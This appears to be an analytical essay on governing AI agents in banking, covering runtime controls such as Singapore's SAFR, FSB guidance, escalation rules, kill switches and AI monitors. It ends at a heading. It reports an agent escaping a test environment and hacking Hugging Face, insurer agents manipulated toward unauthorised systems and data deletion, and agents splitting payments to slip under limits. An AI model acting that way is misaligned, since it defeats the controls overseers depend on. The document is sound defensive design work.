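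The evidence for this in banking is thin. Sisodia relies partly on an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Unrestricted access to a GPT model improved students' practice work but could leave them worse at problems they later did alone, while a version with learning safeguards avoided much of the harm. A large study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Sisodia also cites, is somewhat more encouraging because novices gained much more from an AI assistant than experienced workers did. But higher output with the assistant doesn't establish that they could manage without it.

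Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, try to measure the danger before a bank automates a role. They work at the AI lab of Santander, the Spanish bank. Their main concern here is tacit knowledge, which is judgement that people build up through practice and can't fully write down. They score the risk of losing it from 0 to 1:

Risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

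Codifiability is how far someone could turn the judgement into rules, irreversibility reflects how long it takes to train a replacement, and criticality is how much damage an error does. For a role that needs five years' experience, the three scores are 0.41, 0.44 and 0.64, which gives a risk of about 0.56. This is below 0.70, the level at which the bank should keep the human role.

The risk score may not stay below the threshold for long. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues assume that the risk rises by 0.03 a year as AI handles the routine cases, which would bring the score to 0.71 after five years. Staff would have had less practice throughout those years, so a bank that waits for the score to cross the threshold before acting would be trying to preserve a skill that has already begun to decline.

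Their protocol only partly supports the cautious position. They test each role for net benefit, tacit knowledge, resilience, regulatory exposure and public trust, in that order, and stop at the first test it fails. A British loan-approval role scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so it is classed as "hybrid", which means the AI executes and a person supervises. A branch adviser whom customers expect to meet in person scores 0.90 on trust, so the AI assists and the person decides. Because the regulatory test comes earlier, a loan officer whom customers trusted just as much would still supervise rather than decide. The weights come from discussions within the lab and are not Santander's policy, and there are no results yet from checking them against past automation decisions.

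Handlers keep their skills through practice, and a bank can provide that practice without reserving whole classes of decision for people. It could give handlers one file in ten to investigate and decide from scratch, with the agent's work hidden. It might need to do this even under the cautious position, because a handler who always starts from a file the agent prepared still makes the decision but no longer learns how to find the evidence.

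### Slow, inconsistent and biased people

Delay hurts customers too. Someone waiting for a loan decision may lose the flat they want to buy, and a fraud victim may need their money back today. Customers also seem to care less about human service than they first say. In a survey reported in Retail Banker International's *Are customer expectations moving faster than banks*, 68% said they preferred human support, but they became six times more likely to choose AI when the alternative was waiting for a person. More than half said they would leave a queue within 15 minutes.

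The survey was about customer support, and people who would rather ask a chatbot about a card than wait on the phone may feel differently about an agent refusing them a mortgage. The better reply is that most customers wouldn't have to wait. If the agent can approve requests but only staff can refuse them, only customers facing a refusal have to wait. A delay of a few hours is usually worth the chance of a different answer, but not for a customer whose account the bank has already frozen, which is why the time limit on a hold matters so much.

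People are also inconsistent. Two handlers can read the same file and reach different decisions, and one handler may be harsher late in the day. Software that applies the same tested rule every time is fairer in that respect, although an AI agent's answers can vary too. But because people vary, a hundred handlers are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that AI systems tend to fail together when conditions are new or hostile, so removing people also removes a separate line of defence. If an agent mistakes back pay for stolen money, every customer in Amir's position may lose access to their account on the same morning.

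The objection about bias is harder to answer. Wachter warned the Treasury Committee that AI carries discrimination in past lending into the future, but people made many of those lending decisions. Having staff decide refusals again could restore the original source of the discrimination. Automation might also help some customers whom banks have served badly. The Financial Inclusion Commission's *Impact on AI on Retail Financial Services, Roundtable for Mills Review* suggests that AI tools acting in consumers' interests could help close the gap in access to financial services.

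Supporters of human decisions can argue that a biased model can harm everyone who applies, rather than just the customers one loan officer sees. But a bank can run the same application through a model a thousand times with one detail changed, which it can't do with a loan officer. Galina Andreeva, who studies credit at Edinburgh, told the Treasury Committee that fear of being accused of discrimination had led banks to stop collecting much of the personal data they would need to compare outcomes. Without that data, a bank can't tell whether its staff or its software treats applicants more fairly, so avoiding bias is a weak reason to prefer either.

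## The case for setting authority action by action

An agent that pays valid claims but leaves refusals to people already has two levels of authority. Supporters of the middle position would extend this approach to every action an agent can take. A bank would decide separately whether its disputes agent may read a card record, refund £400 or refuse a claim, and under what conditions.

Banks have tended to oversee the model rather than its individual actions. They test it before launch, approve it for a purpose and review it later. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes a shift from this "static" oversight towards controls that apply when a system acts. Testing can show that an agent usually handles disputes well, but the bank also needs to know whether it wants to pay a particular refund to a particular account at that moment.

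A single rating for the whole agent also works badly. If the bank bases the rating on the agent's riskiest action, a handler has to approve every look-up. If it uses the most common action, the agent can send money to a stranger as freely as it opens a file.

### Different authority for different actions

IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has a framework for AI agents that traces their risk to factors such as what they can do, how reversible their actions are and how autonomous they are. Autonomy is the factor a bank can choose, so it could start from the likely harm and the chance of undoing it. For the disputes agent, the result might look like this:

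| Action | Harm if the agent is wrong | Can the bank undo it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the card record | Small, unless it opens the wrong customer's file | Not if private details have leaked | Act alone |
| Block the card for an hour | The customer can't pay for her shopping | Yes, by unblocking it | Act alone |
| Refund up to £500 to the card account | The bank loses up to £500 | Yes, if the money is still there | Act alone |
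| Refund more than £500 to the card account | The bank loses more | Yes, if the money is still there | Act with approval |
| Refuse a claim | The customer loses money the bank owes her | Yes, if she complains | Act with approval |
| Send a refund to any other account | A criminal may receive it | Often not | None |

The right level can also change from hour to hour. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the Board's June draft recommended that systems grant, change or revoke an agent's permissions in real time, depending on its behaviour and the context. Suppose the disputes agent normally pays about 150 refunds an hour and suddenly pays 600. Its limit could drop from £500 to zero until somebody finds out why. The cause might be a fault in the agent, or thieves might have stolen a shop's card data, in which case most of the claims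 would be genuine.

### The framework from Singapore

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a detailed design for this kind of control. MAS developed it with financial institutions and fintechs under BuildFin.ai, its programme for responsible AI in finance (FinTech Global, *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance*, 2026).

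SAFR is not supervisory guidance. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR sets no regulatory expectations and doesn't anticipate what future guidance might contain. A bank in Singapore can therefore ignore SAFR without breaking a rule, and adopting it doesn't prove compliance.

The framework covers agents that can act on their own, not those that only make recommendations for a person to review. Fintech News Singapore gives starting payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications as examples. The software vendor Akka quotes a passage from SAFR that calls traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible" at the volume and speed of agents' decisions. SAFR proposes that software check every action and send only some to people.

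The design has four components, which Treblle, another software vendor, lists by name:

- Agent Identity establishes which agent is making a request, so the bank can tell its disputes agent from its lending agent or from an impostor.
- The Controls Repository stores the bank's rules, such as limits and prohibitions.
- The Disposition Engine compares each proposed action with the rules and chooses an outcome.
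- The Audit Log keeps a record for whoever later has to review the decision or put it right.

Each bank sets the rules for its own agents. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the aim as keeping agents within the mandates, policies and risk boundaries that each institution has defined in advance.

The engine can reach four outcomes. Deny blocks the action, Escalate holds it until a person decides, and Auto-Execute lets it go ahead. Observe also lets it go ahead but flags it, as Fintech News Singapore explains. The name could mislead a bank into treating Observe as a form of approval. By the time anyone looks at a flagged refund, the customer already has the money, so the agent has acted alone. The bank should use Observe only where it can tolerate mistakes.

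### The £400 claim goes through the check

The rules below are invented, but a bank using SAFR would need something like them for its disputes agent:

```
Action:       refund a disputed card payment
Deny if:      the payee is not the original card account
Escalate if:  the amount is over £500
Escalate if:  the customer's refunds over 30 days would exceed £1,000
Observe if:   this is at least her third claim in 30 days
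Otherwise:    Auto-Execute
If several rules apply, use the strictest outcome.
```

The customer disputes the £400 payment to the electronics shop, and the agent finds that the order came from a device she has never used. The refund then takes five steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do, which is to refund £400 to the customer's card account for this dispute.
2. The identity component confirms that the request came from the disputes agent and that the bank hasn't suspended it.
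3. The engine fetches the rules for refunds. It looks up the original account, the customer's other claims and her running total in the bank's own records.
4. The amount is under £500, the account matches, and she has made no other claims. The outcome is Auto-Execute.
5. The log records the request, the facts, the version of the rules and the outcome, and the payment system credits the £400.

All this might take less than a second. Changing one fact at a time produces the other three outcomes:

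| What changes | Outcome | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Auto-Execute | The customer gets £400 at once |
| The disputed payment is £650 | Escalate | The refund waits for a handler |
| She wants the £400 in a different account | Deny | The agent can't send it there |
| She has already had refunds of £30 and £45 this month | Observe | She gets £400 at once, and a handler reviews all three claims the next day |

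The bank can still accept the customer's claim when it stops the agent from sending the £400 to a different account. If she wants the money elsewhere because she is changing banks, the agent can explain the rule and propose a refund to the original account. The same rule keeps the money from a thief who has taken over her banking app.

Paying a third claim at once can be reasonable. Somebody who has stolen a card number may well use it several times, so three claims in a month can be a sign that the customer is telling the truth. The three refunds total £475, a modest amount for the bank to risk overnight. A bank that had seen many false third claims could change that line of the rules to Escalate.

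Refusals would need their own rule. Escalating every refusal would build the cautious position into the framework, but a bank could also write rules so loose that nearly every action went ahead. SAFR gives a bank a way to enforce its rules, but the bank has to decide how strict they should be.

### Turning policy into permissions

Software can check a rule only if it can test every term. It can easily test "over £500", but somebody has to turn "unusual" into a measurement, such as more than three times the customer's largest payment in the past year. A requirement that staff treat customers fairly can't become a single test, although a bank can turn parts of it into rules about waiting times, evidence and refusals.

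Engineers are also working on permissions attached to individual payments. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an internet standards draft still in progress, deals with the last step before money moves. An agent can produce a payment instruction and the payment network can confirm who sent it, but neither gives the agent authority to make that particular payment. The draft ties authority to the amount, source account, beneficiary, payment network and a period of time. Under such a scheme, permission to refund the customer £400 wouldn't allow a £400 payment to anyone else. If the bank also made each permission single-use, an agent that repeated the task couldn't pay her twice.

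A written rule also keeps an agent's behaviour from becoming policy by default. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the June draft, warns that an institution's authority can come to reside in a model's behaviour without anyone noticing. For example, a bank might have no rule on repeat claims, but its agent happens to refuse most fourth claims. Staff may start to think of this as policy. If the supplier then updates the model and the agent starts paying fourth claims, nobody can say which behaviour the bank intended.

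Explicit rules do create work, because somebody has to own each one, test it, and update it when products or fraud patterns change. If the bank raises its refund limit in the policy manual but not in the repository, the agent will keep escalating refunds that staff think it can pay.

### When the agent must ask

The simplest trigger for escalation is the amount of money involved, though setting the threshold requires a separate calculation. This trigger misses cases in which a decision about a small sum could do serious harm, so a bank also needs triggers based on the customer, the evidence and the pattern of activity.

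The Paypers reports an FCA example of good practice in which a firm kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable. The firm's chatbot used the list to flag people who might need a human adviser. A disputes agent could do the same if a customer mentioned a recent bereavement, whether the claim was for £40 or £4,000.

Uncertainty can also trigger escalation. *Article 14 at runtime*, a first-person essay named after the part of the EU's AI Act that covers human oversight, argues that a risk score helps an overseer only if it comes with a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a bank escalates any refund with a fraud risk above 0.5. Two refunds each score 0.4, but the likely range is 0.35 to 0.45 for the first and 0.1 to 0.7 for the second. The bank would pay both if it checked only the score, but checking the top of the range as well would send the second to a handler.

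Each new trigger requires more handlers. Besides the seven or so who check 300 refusals a day, the bank would need four or five to check 200 large refunds and another four or five to check 200 third claims. Without them, the queue would grow every day.

### What the handler receives

A handler who gets a one-line request to approve £650 has to start the investigation again or trust the agent. Treblle counts a consistent format for the evidence in an escalation among the gaps that SAFR itself identifies. For the £650 dispute, a useful handover might contain:

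| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | Refund £650 to the customer's card account |
| Why the agent had to ask | The amount is over the £500 limit |
| The customer's account, in her own words | "I've never heard of this shop" |
| Evidence for paying | The order came from a device she hasn't used before |
| Evidence against paying | The parcel went to her address |
| What the agent hasn't established | Whether anyone else at home uses the card |
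| What the agent has already done | Blocked the card and told her to expect an answer today |
| When the request expires | 17:00 |

The handler should be able to open the original records, because an agent that has misread the delivery address will also write a misleading summary. She needs more choices than yes and no, such as asking the customer a question or passing the file to a fraud specialist. She also needs to know why the case was escalated. If the amount was the only trigger, she can concentrate on whether the claim is sound, but if there is a warning about a possible scam, she should probably call the customer first.

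National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. When risks emerged, staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate issues or challenge decisions.

### If nobody answers

An escalated action needs a deadline, and the bank has to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds by then. Approving the action by default would give the agent the most authority when handlers are busiest, which could be during a wave of fraud. But if the default is refusal, customers would lose out because the bank is short of staff.

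Passing the case on is usually better. MindBridge's software for following up audit findings moves an item to the next responsible role if its owner ignores it for a set time, and logs the move. A bank could likewise send the £650 refund to a team leader after two hours and a duty manager after six.

The bank still needs a final default in case the duty manager doesn't answer either, and that default should depend on the action. For a payment to a new payee, the request should expire, because the money may be impossible to recover. For the £650 refund, the bank could risk its own money to spare the customer a wait. It would credit her provisionally at the end of the day and tell her that it may take the money back.

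Someone has to be on duty to review payments that the agent holds on suspicion of crime, such as Amir's £1,300 transfer. Without a review, letting the hold lapse could send the money to a criminal, and continuing it could make an innocent customer miss his rent.

Approvals should expire too. If the shop refunds the customer on Saturday and a handler approves Friday's request on Monday, the customer gets her money twice. Running the check again just before payment would prevent this.

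### What changed in the international guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) moved closer to this position between its draft of 10 June 2026 and its final text of 15 October. The draft recommended human approval for high-risk actions, and Reuters gave transactions above certain thresholds as an example. The FSB then added the risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask. CNA reports that the final text also calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses.

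Risk-based triggers work better than triggers based on amount alone. A £500 threshold stops a £650 refund to the customer's own account but misses a £400 payment to a stranger, which is more dangerous. A risk-based trigger can catch both payments.

The FSB doesn't go as far as SAFR. Its draft matched human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the same five factors in the final text. A "use" could be handling card disputes as a whole. A bank can combine the two approaches by using the FSB's factors to decide how closely to control the disputes agent, then writing separate rules for refunds, refusals and card blocks.

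Setting authority action by action is also consistent with dropping the advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Controls on staff generally apply to a person's job as a whole, but a bank can allow an agent to take one action and forbid another.

According to CNA, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents because of the feedback it received, growing interest among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The FSB also warns firms against excessive caution. According to PYMNTS, its final report lists "reduced competitiveness" and a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI.

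None of this is binding on banks. The draft described its 12 practices as a menu, said they were not intended to set an international standard, and let smaller firms use only the relevant parts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final version as a practical toolkit that firms can tailor to their context and risks. The FSB plans to update it as necessary.

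### How the industry responded

Large firms and trade associations welcomed the FSB's general approach in their responses to the June draft. JPMorganChase said it was "strongly aligned" with practices that are outcomes-focused, risk-based and proportionate to an AI system's use and impact. The Global Financial Markets Association broadly accepted the draft's account of the benefits and risks in its letter of 21 July (GFMA, 2026). The American Bankers Association and the German and Spanish banking associations also responded (FSB, 2026).

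Banks have good reason to support a risk-based approach, because it lets each bank decide what counts as risky. A bank could require approval above £50,000 for an agent whose largest dispute is £3,000, and truthfully report that it has a clear trigger for approval. Broad agreement on the principle is therefore weak evidence that firms would accept strict limits.

Britain may develop its own version. According to The Paypers, the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agentic finance that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. These topics overlap a good deal with SAFR's components. However, National Law Review reports that the FCA proposes no new rules in its October publication on good practice and expects firms to apply existing ones to AI.

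### Cases that no rule covers

An agent will sooner or later meet a situation that the people who wrote its rules didn't imagine. A bank can limit the damage by listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not do. If a customer persuades a disputes agent to raise her overdraft limit, the engine denies the change because it isn't on the agent's list, even though nobody thought to forbid it.

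A list of permitted actions helps less when the action is familiar but the circumstances aren't, as with the customer who mentions a call from someone claiming to be on the bank's security team. A rule that escalates all refusals would let a handler see what she said. A rule triggered by any mention of such a call would work only if the agent noticed the remark, which depends on its reliability.

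Adding a trigger after every surprise can make an agent stop too often. *The AI Intervention Layer*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, warns that overly aggressive checks make a system less useful and erode its users' trust. If a disputes agent had to ask a person about half of its refunds, most customers would be no better off than they were with the old queue.

### Large actions in small pieces

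A limit on each action gives people a reason to split one large action into several small ones. A criminal who wants £1,200 could make three claims of £400, each under the £500 limit. An agent might also do this without criminal intent if its goal is to settle a £1,200 dispute quickly and it finds that smaller refunds go through faster.

The usual reply is to limit each customer's total refunds as well. Under the £1,000 rule, the criminal still gets the first two refunds, worth £800, and the third waits for a handler. A gang with 25 accounts could take £20,000 without exceeding any customer's limit, so the bank would also need to limit totals for each shop, device and receiving account. A genuine victim of several thefts would exceed her limit too, so it makes more sense to escalate her case than to deny the refund.

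Running totals of payments to a customer have to include every agent that can pay them. If a complaints agent can offer £400 as compensation while the disputes agent refunds £400, two separate counters will each record only £400 of the £800.

Refunds can also exceed a limit when requests arrive at the same time. Suppose a customer with a £1,000 limit has already had £600 in refunds, and two more requests for £400 each arrive together. The engine adds each one separately to the £600, gets £1,000 both times and allows both, so the customer ends up with £1,400. The bank can prevent this by reserving the money against the limit as soon as the first request arrives, much as a hotel reserves part of a guest's card balance at check-in.

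### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Actions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Visual Summary's *Runtime Governance for Agentic AI* criticises guardrails that inspect individual steps because they miss the risk of the whole sequence. For example, a customer service agent could change a customer's phone number, send a security code to the new number, add a payee and then send that payee £400. A bank might sensibly allow each step, but a thief can take over an account by following the same sequence.

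A bank could check the plan before the agent starts. Deloitte's *AI observability and monitoring* proposes a control point that evaluates the agent's intended steps, their order, the data involved and the systems they affect, though Deloitte sells advice on such systems. But agents revise their plans as they work, so the bank would have to repeat the check after every change. A simpler rule could block payments to new payees for 48 hours after anyone changes a phone number. It would catch this sequence whatever the agent had planned, but the bank would have to know about the danger beforehand.

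Passing work between agents creates a related problem. Ramasamy, who responded to the FSB as an individual, argues that the unit of risk is the hand-off between agents, where information and accountability can get lost. A disputes agent might conclude that the bank should refund £400 if the shop confirms that it never sent the goods. If the payments agent receives only "refund £400", it will make a payment that is within its permissions but that nobody properly authorised.

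The condition therefore has to stay attached to the request, and the engine has to check it before the money moves. The Asian Banker reports that the minimum-access rule in the FSB's draft also covers sub-agents. That rule would stop a disputes agent from gaining extra powers by passing work to another agent, but it wouldn't restore a condition that somebody left out.

### A permitted action for a bad reason

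The check tests the agent's proposed action, which reveals little about the agent's reasons for it. For example, a criminal might write in his dispute form that a manager has already confirmed the fraud. If the agent believes him and proposes an ordinary £400 refund to the card account, the engine will allow it.

Supporters of the framework can reply that a limit works without knowledge of the agent's reasons. Whatever the agent believes, it can't pay this customer more than £500 at once or £1,000 in a month without a person's approval. The engine can also check facts independently of the agent. For example, it could allow the refund only if the bank's own records contain an order from an unfamiliar device, so that the criminal's false statement would make no difference.

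This reply works much better for payments than for judgements about people, because action-by-action checks are better at limiting what an agent can spend than at making it fair. An agent could refuse claims because customers write poor English, and every refusal would look like a normal use of its authority. Requiring the agent to explain its decisions would help only a little, since its explanations may not match its actual reasons. A handler who decides a case from the original evidence might correct the result, but the bank would probably find the pattern only by comparing many refusals.

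### Making sure the agent can't avoid the check

A check has no effect if the agent can reach the payment system by another route. ISACA distinguishes the point where software decides whether an action should proceed from the point where it enforces that decision. Many organisations can score risk or detect anomalies, but the action still goes ahead because nothing in the live process can stop it. For the disputes agent, enforcement means that the payment system rejects any refund without a valid permission from the engine, and that the agent can't issue permissions or edit the rules.

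This separation matters because an instruction to stay within limits would be poor protection against an agent looking for a way around them. CNA links policymakers' concern about AI circumventing safeguards to a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The bank also has to decide what happens when the check itself fails. ISACA warns that an intervention layer becomes a new point of failure if this behaviour isn't defined. If the Disposition Engine stops working, refunds can wait until it recovers, but card blocks are urgent because a thief may be using the card. The bank may therefore want the agent to keep only the power to block cards during the outage.

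## The case for wide delegation with automated supervision

Even when a bank sets separate rules for each action, refusals and large refunds still wait in a queue for a handler. Supporters of wide delegation would let the agent settle most operational cases alone, including refusals. People would set its goals, budget and limits, while software monitored its work and alerted someone when something looked wrong.

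If the agent refused the £400 claim, a second AI system would compare the refusal with the evidence and the bank's policy. A person would look at the case only if that system raised an alert, the claimant appealed, or the case was picked for a sample check.

### Who argues for it

Most advocates of wide delegation sell something a bank would need to achieve it. EY's *Why agentic AI in banking will make execution the measure of success* describes a "human-by-exception" model, in which agents act within guardrails and people step in when judgement, regulation or elevated risk requires it. In McKinsey's *Banking and AI*, senior partner Saptarshi Ganguly expects people to oversee agents at first and to be much less involved over time. BCG's *How retail banks can put agentic AI to work* proposes giving labour-intensive tasks to "supervised and auditable" agents so staff can concentrate on exceptions,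 judgement and customers.

All three firms earn fees from advising banks on projects like these, but they don't claim the work is finished. Ganguly says very few of the banks' pilots have scaled, and EY would set up permissions, monitoring and audit trails before giving agents any real autonomy.

Regulators and academics tend to stop short of the consultants' position. The FSB came closest in its June draft. According to The Asian Banker, it favoured human-in-command oversight, in which people set the boundaries for agents, because reviewing every decision doesn't scale. But the FSB also suggested in the draft that a board could prohibit fully automated decisions in critical business areas. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) thinks the most plausible near-term outcome is "bounded autonomy", in which agents work as supervised assistants, monitors and tightly limited executors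 within human decision processes.

### What human review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of an agent doing a customer service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge for using a model, often account for only 20 to 25%.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, repeats these figures as a McKinsey finding in a letter to The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, titled *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. His company also sells to firms that build AI systems, but his conclusion is closer to the middle position. He wants human review to depend on the risk, and would keep it for suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients.

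McKinsey gives no sample or method for the estimate. The split covers only variable costs, so it leaves out infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. It also applies to customer service, and McKinsey notes that tasks such as writing code have much higher token costs.

A high share for oversight doesn't mean that people check most cases. When agents take on new customers for a bank, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of the runs. Suppose the model costs 25p per dispute and ten minutes of a handler's time costs £5. For a bank with 4,000 disputes a day, the daily costs would be:

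| Share of disputes reviewed | Model | Handlers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | £1,000 | £20,000 | £21,000 |
| 15% | £1,000 | £3,000 | £4,000 |
| None | £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 |

With 15% reviewed, handlers account for three quarters of the cost, which matches McKinsey's estimate. But the bank is already saving £17,000 of a possible £20,000 a day. Ending the remaining review would save the other £3,000, and eight extra wrong refunds of £400 a day would cost more than that.

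In McKinsey's example of opening a bank account, five to seven agents do the work and two to four teams of people oversee them. The total cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. A bank can therefore get most of the saving while keeping people involved.

Supporters argue more convincingly that human review makes growth expensive. In another McKinsey example, an agent that takes on 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises that to only $15,000 to $20,000. Human review doesn't get cheaper per case, because each file takes a handler as long as the last. A bank that expects ten times as many cases has to review a smaller share of them or hire many more people.

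McKinsey's *Agentic AI will shake up banking, shrinking global profit pools* estimates that agents could cut operating costs by 20% or more, while McKinsey's *Banking’s agentic AI opportunity* puts the reduction at 15 to 20% in its most likely scenario. Both estimates cover everything agents might change in a bank, so neither isolates the saving from removing approvals. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* reports that well-run AI projects in customer care cut quality assurance costs by 20 to 30%, and links this to fewer manual reviews.

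McKinsey also expects competition to take away most of the banks' gains. Customers could then get cheaper banking, which supporters can fairly count as a benefit. A bank that reviewed far more of its agents' decisions than its rivals did would struggle to match their prices.

### Payments that can't wait for a person

A bank has a few seconds to accept or decline a card payment. An instant transfer can reach a criminal about as quickly, and the criminal can immediately send the money on. An employee who reviews the payment two minutes later can only try to recover the money. The bank therefore has to let software stop suspicious payments or accept that many will go through.

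The volume of monitoring also supports wide delegation. The Asian Banker reports that the large bank whose agent proposes fraud rules monitors more than 80 million signals a day, or over 900 a second. Even Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, accepts part of this argument. In its response to the FSB, it agreed that not adopting AI can itself create risk, and mentioned the monitoring of fraud and financial crime.

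But a fixed rule or a scoring model can stop a payment within seconds, faster than an agent could work through a plan. At the bank with 80 million signals, the agent works behind the live checks.

Speed is also a much better reason to let software hold a payment than to let it make the final decision. Amir's £1,300 transfer needed an immediate hold, but the final decision could wait. Most disputes and loan applications don't need a decision within seconds. A customer will be glad to get a £400 refund immediately, but a quick decision doesn't help her if it wrongly refuses the refund.

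Speed does favour wider automation in monitoring the agent. The FSB's draft points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. If the disputes agent took 200 steps per case, it would take 800,000 a day. At two seconds per step, reading them would take 444 hours, so the bank would need about 59 people just to skim the logs.

### The precedent of automated trading

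For many years, financial firms have let software act without an employee approving each action. For example, a broker's computers can split a customer's order into smaller orders and send them to several exchanges. Gong describes agents as the third generation of this automation. The first generation automated fixed rules, the second automated predictions, and agents can automate a whole sequence of work.

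Supporters of wide delegation can point out that regulators required software to apply limits before an order reaches the market, rather than requiring a person to approve every order. Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, showed what can happen when those limits are missing.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012 a fault in Knight's order router, the software that sent its orders to exchanges, flooded the market with trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what happened in its settlement order. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failure that began years earlier:

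1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
2. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
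3. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. After the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server switched on the old function. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending new orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.
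5. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, send alerts or stop orders, and it fell behind when volumes were high.
6. Technicians tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and a short position of about $3.15 billion in other stocks. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for every minute of the fault. The fault also affected other investors, as prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

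The Knight case is a warning about relying on people to watch a screen, as well as about automation. Knight's staff noticed the position when the market opened, but they needed a control that would stop the orders automatically. Knight already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

### What the rules require

Knight was already breaking the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which was adopted in November 2010. The rule still governs brokers with direct access to American markets. Before an order reaches the market, a broker's controls must block it if it would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit, has an erroneous price or size, or looks like a duplicate. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

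Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate a few months before the failure. Because of a drafting error he didn't notice, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule.

European Union standards for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, also require firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Knight had no procedure for halting its router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it.

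### Switching off a disputes agent

A bank could copy much of this. Suppose a fault makes the disputes agent pay ten £400 refunds a second. Over 45 minutes it would pay out £10.8 million. A payment system that limited the agent to £100,000 an hour would stop it after 25 seconds, even if nobody had noticed or understood the fault.

Staff also need a way to stop the agent before they know what went wrong. Knight's technicians made things worse by trying to repair a system that was still trading. A bank should first withdraw the agent's access to payments and customer records, then list the cases it left unfinished, and then look for the cause. Withdrawing access is safer than instructing the agent to stop, because the agent might misread the instruction.

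A trading firm can usually stop sending orders for an hour, at some cost, but a bank that stops its disputes agent still has customers waiting. Without the agent, the bank would need about 90 handlers for the day's 4,000 disputes. If it had kept only the 13 or so needed to review 15% of them, they could settle about 600 a day, and the backlog would grow by about 3,400 a day. Managers would then have a strong reason to leave a suspect agent running while they investigated. A shutdown control is less useful the harder it is for the bank to manage without the agent, so some of the savings from wide delegation have to pay for spare staff or a simpler backup system.

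### One AI system watching another

Limits on money can stop a runaway agent, but they won't reveal that it has refused a valid claim. Supporters propose catching such errors with a monitor, usually another language model with its own instructions.

Suppose the agent decides to refuse the £400 claim. The monitor receives the bank's refund policy, the card record, the customer's messages and a log of the agent's steps. It checks whether the agent opened the right records and whether the evidence supports a refusal, then scores the decision. If the score suggests a mistake, the system holds the letter until a handler has read the file. Simpler software can also track overall figures, such as the share of claims the agent has refused in the past hour.

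The runtime check described earlier applies fixed rules, whereas a monitor can assess evidence that no rule covers. It might detect the customer's remark about a call from the bank's security team even if nobody had written a rule for it. A monitor can also examine how the agent reached its answer. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) cites a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer's tests found that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

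The FSB's draft calls this kind of oversight "AI-in-the-loop". The monitoring system alerts people when an agent misses its performance targets or drifts outside its limits. The Asian Banker reports that financial authorities in the International Organization of Securities Commissions are experimenting with a similar approach, using AI to assess other AI systems, which the organisation calls "AI as a judge".

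In theory, a monitor saves a lot of work. Suppose the agent makes 40 mistakes in its 4,000 decisions a day, and the monitor catches nine in ten of these and wrongly flags 2% of the good decisions. Handlers then receive about 115 alerts, of which 36 are real mistakes, and four mistakes get through. Checking the alerts takes about 19 hours, so three people could do work that would take about 90 if they had to check every file.

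### When the monitor shares the agent's mistakes

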